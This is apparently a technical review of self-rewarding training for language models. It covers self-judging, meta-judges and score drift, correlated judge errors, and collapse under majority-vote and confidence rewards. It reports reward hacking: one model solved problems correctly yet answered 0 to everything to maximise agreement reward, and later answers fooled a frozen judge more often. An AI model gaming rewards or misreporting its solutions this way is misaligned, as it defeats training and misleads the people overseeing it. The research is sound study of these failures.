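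So a task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. The same should apply to written proofs. Confirming that each step follows is easier than finding the idea behind the proof, but this doesn't help a judge that can't follow the steps. Judging in smaller pieces can help, as it did in the step-by-step version of the self-rewarding loop. Formal proofs don't need a model's verdict because a proof checker can verify them.

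### Facts

For factual questions, judging an answer seems no easier than writing one. If a model never learned who won a match, asking it to check its answer gives it no new information. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark. No model gained as much as one percentage point from judging its own answers. The 72B Qwen-2 model, which answered 41.5% correctly, gained 0.3 points.

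More recent work complicates the explanation by showing that a model can recognise a half-learned fact without being able to produce it. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer faster than the ability to recognise it.

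The same pattern appeared in commercial models. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it checked one correct and one false score separately, picked the one it accepted, and chose at random when it accepted both or neither, it would pick the correct score about 84% of the time, which is a very useful value of $a$.

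That figure probably overstates what self-training could achieve. The researchers supplied the false scores, while in self-training the wrong answers come from the model. A model already treats its own wrong answers as plausible, so they should be harder for it to reject. The near-zero gains on Natural Questions are more relevant to a self-rewarding loop because those models judged their own answers, although the models were older. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own samples.

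They also found that models trained on the new answer to a fact that had changed stopped giving the old answer, but still accepted both when asked. A model that accepts both can't judge which is current. It could look the fact up, but the improvement would then come from the source, and the model would still have to decide which source to trust.

### Correcting an answer without help

A model can also use its own judgment to revise an answer instead of choosing between several. Revision improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models' accuracy on reasoning problems did not improve, and often fell, when they reviewed their work without outside feedback.

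That result no longer holds for language models in general. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 routinely check and revise their work before they answer. But they acquired much of this skill through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program could check the results, so it isn't evidence that a model can learn to find its errors using only its own judgments.

More reasoning doesn't always help either. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, greater reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models produced the right fact. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Extra reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned, and it may give the model more opportunity to generate reasons for accepting a statement.

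### Research judgment

Some judgments can't be checked against an answer key. People can recognise a great play without being able to write one, and Davidson and colleagues call cases like this aesthetic. Research judgment is somewhat similar, and it matters because AI developers want models to take over more of their research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart. To estimate human accuracy,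 the team checked how often these preferences matched the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, and none of them was clearly better or worse than guessing. The margin of error for each model was about ten points, so their ranking means little. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, up from 48% at low effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents but scored near chance on this one.

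A self-rewarding loop compares answers to the same prompt, and the models did worst on pairs of that kind. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, but its overall score implies that it matched the experts on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although the rubric prohibited this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is small, but the bias would be serious in training because it would reward proposals for sticking to the question, whether or not they were good.

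The expert labels are opinions, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see which succeeded. On the LessWrong post about *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. People or models with more resources might judge the proposals better.

Other tests use different standards. *TastyBench*, an early research update, found that models were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, but cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of research quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This comparison gives no credit for a good idea that nobody else pursued. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*,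 Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. The model chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best expert attempt to reach the same score, although the uncertainty was wide (an advantage of between 1.15 and 4.37 times). A model in *TasteVal* could test an idea and revise its judgment after seeing the result, whereas in *TASTE* it had only its own opinion of two written proposals.

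## A model that judges its own judgments, and how its scores drift

The plain self-rewarding loop never directly trains the model to judge, and its judging improved only slightly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2025, first released in July 2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues tried to train the judge as well, by having the same model act as a meta-judge that chooses between its own judgments. Their measurements give the clearest example of a judge's standard drifting.

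### One round with a meta-judge

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned it on the seed judgments from the original loop, then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. A full round has seven steps:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judges each answer eleven times, using the original five-point scoring prompt. The average becomes the answer's score.
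3. One high-scoring and one low-scoring answer form a preference pair for training the actor.
4. For each prompt, the procedure selects the answer whose eleven scores vary the most.
5. The model, now acting as meta-judge, compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. It sees the question, the answer and the scoring criteria.
6. The results give each judgment a rating, and the judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair for training the judge.
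7. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so each selected answer requires 110 comparisons. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess. They are the values $\varepsilon$ that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of times judgment $m$ beat judgment $n$. This is the same Bradley–Terry model that developers use to fit an ordinary reward model. The weights compensate for position bias. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment 70% of the time, a win in first position counts for 0.3 and a win in second position for 0.7. A judgment that wins in both orders gets a full point. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first, both get equal credit, and the comparison doesn't help to separate them.

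The meta-judge also tended to favour longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment exceeded a length limit.

### Controlling the length of answers

To stop answers from getting longer every round, as they had in the original loop, Wu and colleagues treated answers with similar scores as equally good and used length to choose between them. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the winner is the *shortest* answer that scores at least

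$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the loser is the *longest* answer that scores at most $(1-\rho)\,S_{\min}+\rho\,S_{\max}$. Setting $\rho=0$ switches the rule off.

Take four invented answers and $\rho=0.4$:

| Answer | Score | Length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.6 | 2,800 |
| B | 4.3 | 1,500 |
| C | 3.9 | 2,300 |
| D | 3.6 | 1,200 |

If only scores count, A beats D, and the model learns from a pair in which the longer answer wins. Under the rule, scores of 4.2 or more count as high and scores of 4.0 or less count as low, so B beats C and the shorter answer wins. The drawback is that A's lead over B, which may be real, no longer counts.

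With the rule, average length rose only from 1,899 characters to 2,003 over the four rounds. But the researchers had to tune it by hand, raising $\rho$ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the last. The problem persists with newer judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), training on rubric scores made answers much longer under several judges, and an explicit length penalty kept them short without lowering the reward.

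### What the meta-judge added

Wu and colleagues compared their method with a self-rewarding loop that had length control but no meta-judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of harder requests.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After fine-tuning on seed judgments | 25.5% | 24.2% |
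| Four rounds without a meta-judge | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| Four rounds with a meta-judge | 39.4% | 29.1% |

This was an impressive result for an 8B model in 2024, and it put the model ahead of the first version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. But the meta-judge accounts for only about 4 of the 16.5 points gained on AlpacaEval 2, and its 1.8-point advantage on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the gap between the two methods to better judging. After three rounds, they were only 0.6 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. The gap widened in the fourth round, when the researchers had stopped training the judge and were using stronger length control for the meta-judge version than for the baseline. Stronger length control added only 0.3 points when they tried it on the baseline, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap either.

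### How the scores drifted

Wu and colleagues tracked how the judge was changing by having successive versions of it score the same answers, all written by the original Llama model. After two rounds of judge training, the average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7. The written criteria hadn't changed either, so the whole increase came from the judge.

The meta-judge's choices explain why:

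| How often the meta-judge chose | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| the judgment shown first, over all pairs | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| the judgment shown first, when the scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |

After one round of training, the meta-judge did little more than pick the higher score. The winning judgment in a training pair was almost always the more generous one, so DPO taught the judge to be more generous. Selecting the answers with the most disputed scores probably made this worse. It was meant to find cases where the judge had something to learn, but it also ensured that the meta-judge had both high and low scores to choose from. Nothing in the loop pushed the scores back down. This is an example of a problem that theorists have studied in agents that can change their own goals.

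When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge mostly picked the first. It saw each pair in both orders, so its verdicts could be consistent for at most about a quarter of these pairs. Wu and colleagues say position bias prevented further improvement in the third round, and they trained only the actor in the last two rounds.

The judge kept changing anyway, because the model uses the same weights for both roles. Its agreement with human rankings was 62.8% for the original model, then 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after the four rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the preprint of the same work, suggests that the later decline came from the model's answers growing less like the human-written ones in the test. The test had only 190 prompts, so some of the movement may be noise, but there is no sign of a lasting gain.

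The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs it had chosen itself rose from 55.8% to 64.5%. The loop without a meta-judge reached 64.4%, so the improvement didn't come from judging the judgments.

The five-point criteria stayed in the prompt throughout, but the judge's standard still drifted. Written criteria leave a judge a lot of discretion. When *Judging the Judges* trained the same 4B model under five judges with an identical rubric, the resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the main test. An ordinary post-trained model of the same size scored 0.307, so the choice of judge determined whether the newly trained model beat it.

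### When a lenient judge does harm

A judge that adds half a point to every score doesn't change what DPO or GRPO teaches the model, because both only compare answers to the same prompt. The length-control rule isn't affected either, because its cut-offs move with the scores. But a method with a fixed threshold, such as training on every answer that scores at least 4, would start to accept answers that it used to reject.

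Rising scores also hide differences between answers near the top of the scale. If two answers to the same prompt used to score 3.2 and 3.8, adding 1.5 points to each gives 4.7 and 5, the maximum, so the gap halves. Adding 2 points gives both a 5, and the prompt yields no training pair. Wu and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their five-point scale, since answers increasingly approached the maximum and further improvement became hard to detect. Averaging eleven judgments helps only while some of them still differ. The drifting judge had also begun to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole points, and this preserved some distinctions near the top.

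The worst case is a bonus that depends on some feature of the answer. Suppose the judge adds 0.001 points per character:

| Answer | Quality | Length | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 4 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Long | 3 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The worse answer now wins, and training pushes the model towards it. (With a maximum of 5, the two would tie.) In general, if the judge's score is $q(y)+b+c\,f(y)$, where $q$ is quality and $f$ is the feature, the difference between two answers is

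$$q(y_1)-q(y_2)+c\,\big(f(y_1)-f(y_2)\big)$$

The uniform bonus $b$ cancels, but the feature bonus does not. The order reverses whenever the feature bonus outweighs the difference in quality.

All of these changes raise the average score, so the rise from 4.1 to 4.7 doesn't measure how much harm the drift did. A better test is whether the old and new judges rank the same answers differently, and whether the new judge's extra points go to answers that share some feature, such as length. The human-agreement figures suggest that the new judge ranks answers about as well as the old one did, at least when humans wrote the answers.

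Scores can also rise when the judge doesn't change. Zhou kept a 4B judge frozen and had it assess wrong answers from before and after a round of training against the model's own verdicts. The judge accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, because the later ones were more convincing. A test for this kind of gaming keeps the judge fixed while the answers change, which is the reverse of the test for drift.

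### Who judges the meta-judge?

There is an obvious objection to the whole approach, which runs as follows:

1. A judge can be wrong, so a loop that trains on its verdicts needs some way to check them.
2. A meta-judge is also a language model, so it can be wrong too.
3. The meta-judge therefore needs a check as well, and so does any judge placed above it.
4. There can only be so many levels, so nothing checks the last one.
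5. A chain of judges is no more reliable than the last judge in it.

Together, the premises imply that adding levels can't make the loop trustworthy, but the fifth is false in general. A fallible judge can improve on another fallible judge if they make different mistakes. The first four premises are hard to dispute when every level is a language model, though in formal mathematics a proof checker can replace the models.

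Suppose two judges each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, and the loop keeps only the verdicts on which they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so the verdicts they agree on are right 94% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is $r$, these shares become $0.64+0.16r$ and $0.04+0.16r$:

| Correlation between errors | Judges agree | Right when they agree |
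| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.21 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.56 | 86% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

The two middle values are measurements from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models with two prompts each, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These last three judges were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

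A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar r$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

By this measure, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges to about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2, with an average correlation of 0.39 between judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

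Shared errors limit both panels like these, which vote on the same items, and judges that judge other judges. They should be a bigger problem for Wu and colleagues, who used the same model as actor, judge and meta-judge. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 even between two copies of a model trained with different random seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Judges can also share errors with the actor. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models.

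A second level can still help in practice. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants, added a meta-judge because the first judge sometimes scored conversations too high. The meta-judge lowered the scores of 50 out of 1,500 conversations. A manual check of those 50 confirmed that it had found errors the first judge missed, mostly invented facts, but the check couldn't find errors that both judges missed.

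Changing the procedure can also make a judge more independent without changing the model. Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer to each mathematics problem, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%, though the candidate answer was visible both times. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem and there is a definite answer to compare. It made a weak 1.7B judge worse on coding problems. It also wouldn't carry over directly to Wu and colleagues' experiment, where most of the chat requests have no single right answer.

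*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), calls meta-judging promising but concludes that stacking layers of language models has "limited value". The models share biases, and the extra layers mostly check whether judgments are consistent, not whether they are true. The survey relies mainly on four studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, which is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the measurements of shared errors also support it.

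### Training a judge to be consistent

If meta-judging mostly checks consistency, it is simpler to reward consistency directly. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a judge that compares two answers and writes a critique before its verdict. The judge assesses each pair eight times. The method averages the votes, counting each vote for the first answer as −1 and each vote for the second as +1, then adds the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training. The sign of the total becomes the new label, and a total of zero gives no label.

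Suppose five of the eight votes now favour the first answer, for an average of −0.25, but two of the three earlier labels favoured the second, for an average of +0.33. The total is +0.08, so the new label favours the second answer, against the current majority. GRPO then rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises those that don't. Matching verdicts get a small bonus if their critiques closely resemble the others.

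Average accuracy over five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B was:

| Training | Average |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5% |
| Majority vote alone | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without earlier labels | 70.4% |

Without the earlier labels, the method did slightly worse than no training. These labels keep a temporary swing in the judge's judgments from immediately becoming its new training target. They also preserve early mistakes, and about 9% of the labels were still wrong late in training.

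This design avoids the score inflation in Wu and colleagues' experiment because the judge only picks the better answer and gives no score that could rise. It could still drift towards favouring a particular kind of answer. Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove examples that the model already judged correctly all eight times, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They also tested the judge only on fixed benchmarks and did not use it to train a policy, so it has not been tested on answers optimised to match its preferences.

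## Agreement and confidence as rewards, and why training on them collapses

The judges in the previous sections all wrote a score, a critique or a choice between two answers. A developer can instead compute a reward from how often the model's samples agree, or from how much probability the model gives to its own words. These rewards need no judging skill, and they are simple enough for researchers to work out mathematically what training on them does.

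### Voting on the answer

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer without seeing the solutions. The model writes $N$ solutions $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a question $x$, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The majority-vote reward is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{I}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y)=\mathrm{maj}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\big]$$

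so a solution earns 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose eight solutions end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7. The four that end in 12 earn the reward, and GRPO gives them normalised scores of +1 and the other four −1. If the right answer was 15, the scores for this question push the model away from it.

The method relies on right answers agreeing with each other more than wrong ones do. This is plausible when there are many ways to go wrong, but not when most samples contain the same mistake. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which suits mathematics but rules out most chat requests. Shafayat and colleagues warned in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that long training with agreement as the reward can lead to reward hacking and a collapse in performance.

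### Rewarding certainty

Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model assigns while writing, so they don't need a vote. The main ones are below, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $H$ is entropy.

| Reward | Formula | High when |
| --- | --- | --- |
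| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | the distributions are far from uniform |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | few tokens are plausible at each position |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{L}\log \pi(y\mid x)$ | the tokens in the answer were likely ones |
| Probability | $\pi(y\mid x)$ | the answer as a whole was likely |

All four assume that a model is more often right when it is more certain. They apply to any text, but they don't distinguish certainty about the solution from certainty about the wording.

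### Why the majority answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what these rewards do to a model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check against a known answer.) Their derivation starts from the closed-form solution of the standard post-training objective, with the current policy as the reference model. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for solutions that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, an ideal update changes it to

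$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Take $\beta=1$ and a question where the majority answer, with a probability of 40%, is wrong and the right answer has 35%:

| Ideal updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer |
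| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

The right answer starts five percentage points behind the 40% answer but never earns a reward. If the 40% answer had been right, the same training would have raised the model's accuracy on this question from 40% to 93%. Training that moves probability onto answers the model was already most likely to give is called *sharpening*.

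The repeated growth depends on resetting the reference model after every update. With a reference frozen at the start and $\beta=1$, the majority answer's probability would stop rising at 64%, because going further would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward.

He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same in every round and each real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. The theorem as first stated requires only that the probability rise every round, which isn't enough because ever smaller rises could converge to a value below 1, but the proof uses the stronger condition. The total probability of the other answers eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. If every update is ideal, that factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$.

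To check the conditions, they trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7–15% of the samples, never lost its lead, and had 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, often eight, so chance can more easily change which answer wins when two are close.

The full proof covers only majority voting. The paper sketches a similar argument for rewards that rise with an answer's probability. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because the model's next-token distributions can be very peaked even along an unlikely answer.

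The theorem alone doesn't predict a collapse in accuracy. If the model settled on its original majority answer to every training question, its accuracy on those questions would equal the share of those answers that were right. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single sample, so accuracy would normally improve.

### The rise and the fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with true labels and once with majority votes over eight samples. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on true labels on three sets of competition problems. Later, the vote reward kept rising but agreed less and less with the true reward, and accuracy fell.

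They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the KL penalty and the size of the mini-batches (the portions of a batch used for each update). Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With mini-batches of one, training collapsed within 20 steps. Taking more samples made each vote more reliable but made training collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while with eight or fewer the model completed one pass over the data without collapsing. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Its coefficient was 0.005, so by the closed form even a frozen reference would let the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, which may explain why the penalty helped so little.

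Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit and not an engineering problem. This is a strong conclusion to draw from small models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was an exception. It had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, and its reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout its run.

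The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. The probability reward made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this penalty on length but can reward repetition. The average for those ten tokens is −0.105. If the model adds 30 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.034. In the experiment, the rewards based on token entropy and average log-probability both led to repetitive text.

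To see whether training corrected mistakes, the researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's most likely answer was correct and only increased the model's confidence in it. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome depended mostly on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. These runs show sharpening on single problems, but they didn't use votes, so they don't show how often TTRL corrects mistakes.

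### The model that answered zero

*Reward accuracy* is the share of samples for which the vote reward matches the true reward. He et al. count a model as collapsed when this share falls below 1%. At that point, nearly every sample gets the full reward for a wrong answer. If each question had kept its original majority answer, reward accuracy would have settled at the share of questions where that answer was right, which is well above 1% for a model that can solve a fair number of the questions. So the majority answers must have changed, and the theorem's first condition no longer held.

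In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own samples. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to every question and earned the full reward because all its samples agreed.

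One of the two printed examples asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel with friction. The model derived the right formula and again answered 0.

The model uses the same parameters for every question, so always answering 0 guarantees agreement on all of them. Sharpening each question separately would not produce this behavior, since 0 is unlikely to have been the most common answer to either question at the start. This is both gaming and collapse, because the reward is at its maximum while the answers are identical and nearly all wrong. The model could still solve these two problems but had stopped reporting the solutions.

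### Some models last longer

Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pre-training, improved stably when trained on majority votes. Self-certainty failed in every setting they tried, including some where voting worked. In a separate study by He and colleagues, self-certainty was one of the slowest rewards to fail, so its safety probably depends on the model and the length of training.

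A model that gains little from training on its own votes may gain more if it is fine-tuned differently first. The standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B gained little or nothing from this training. Rahman and colleagues instead fine-tuned the base model on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, and training on votes then improved it. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger, but only when combined with the worked reasoning. The researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so outside labels helped prepare the model for label-free training.

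He et al. used the time a model takes to collapse under voting to predict how much it would gain from ordinary training with true labels. Across seven models, those that lasted longer gained more, and measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth of the computation that ordinary training did. The test as they define it needs true labels, although they say it doesn't, because it uses reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without the right answers.

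### Training on wrong votes

Training on majority votes has sometimes improved models more than sharpening on each question can explain. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with votes on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 samples got 50.8% of the problems right. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question, single samples could reach about that score at best. After training, they were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5B version, the vote had scored 37.3% before training, and single samples reached 48.9% after it. Thirty problems is a small set, but both gains are large.

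Training on a small set of problems also avoided collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of their data. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using different random seeds, and each time the model remained stable on 32 and collapsed on 512. Training on the 40 problems of another competition, AMC 2023, improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024. These results support the original use of TTRL, in which a model adapts to a small set of questions.

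He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was twice that. A simpler reason may also be that a question gives GRPO no further signal once all eight samples agree on it. On 32 problems the model reached near-complete agreement quickly, so most of the 600 steps may have changed the model very little.

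Surprisingly, the model improved even when almost none of the training votes were correct. The researchers trained it on 32 problems where its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the samples, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. This result calls for caution because other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The gain may come more from what the model learned in pre-training than from the votes.

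*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a general explanation. Each update adds up the gradients from every question in a batch, where a question's gradient is the direction in which its rewards would move the model's parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question and matters mainly if the errors on many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

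They make this precise by splitting the update from votes into a part that points in the same direction as the update from true labels and a part at right angles to it. If $R$ is the length of the second part relative to the true-label update, then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority, $s_e$ is the typical size of an error, and $s_g$ is the typical size of a true gradient. $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors point the same way across questions, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true gradients. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and $R$ shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong.

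Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, errors and true gradients are the same size, and $\rho_g=0.022$, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for one model. If the errors are unrelated to one another, $R$ is 0.21 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the true gradients are, $R$ stays above 0.3 at any batch size.

The researchers then compared rewards on the same set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives the cosine between each reward's expected update and the true-label one, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means that the update points away from it. (The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

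| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

The second and third rows have the same number of errors. In the third, the researchers reversed the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors pushed the model towards shorter answers on every question. The value for majority voting was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested.

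This explains how training on majority votes can correct a model's answers even to questions where the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 66 difficult problems for which its majority answer had been wrong. Within 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected by chance. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

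The explanation accounts for the initial rise better than the later collapse. The researchers trained only one model and analysed only its first 20 steps, long before most of the collapses that He and colleagues saw. Even in those steps, training with true labels helped more than training with votes. On the MATH-500 benchmark, majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples started at 74.7% and rose to 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with true labels. The errors from successive steps also had a slight common direction, so they added up faster than unrelated errors would. A habit of answering 0 is an extreme case of this, and increasing the batch size would not average it out.

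### Close races

Sharpening makes the leading answer win, but the first few votes can change which answer leads. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the probability of each outcome. They studied multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single token with its own *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the two leading logits and $\eta$ the effective size of an update. The probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

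$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. If the gap equals $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. Cutting the update size to a quarter doubles the gap relative to the noise, and the runner-up's chance falls to about 2%. Smaller updates therefore make the outcome more predictable but not more accurate, since the original leader may be the wrong answer.

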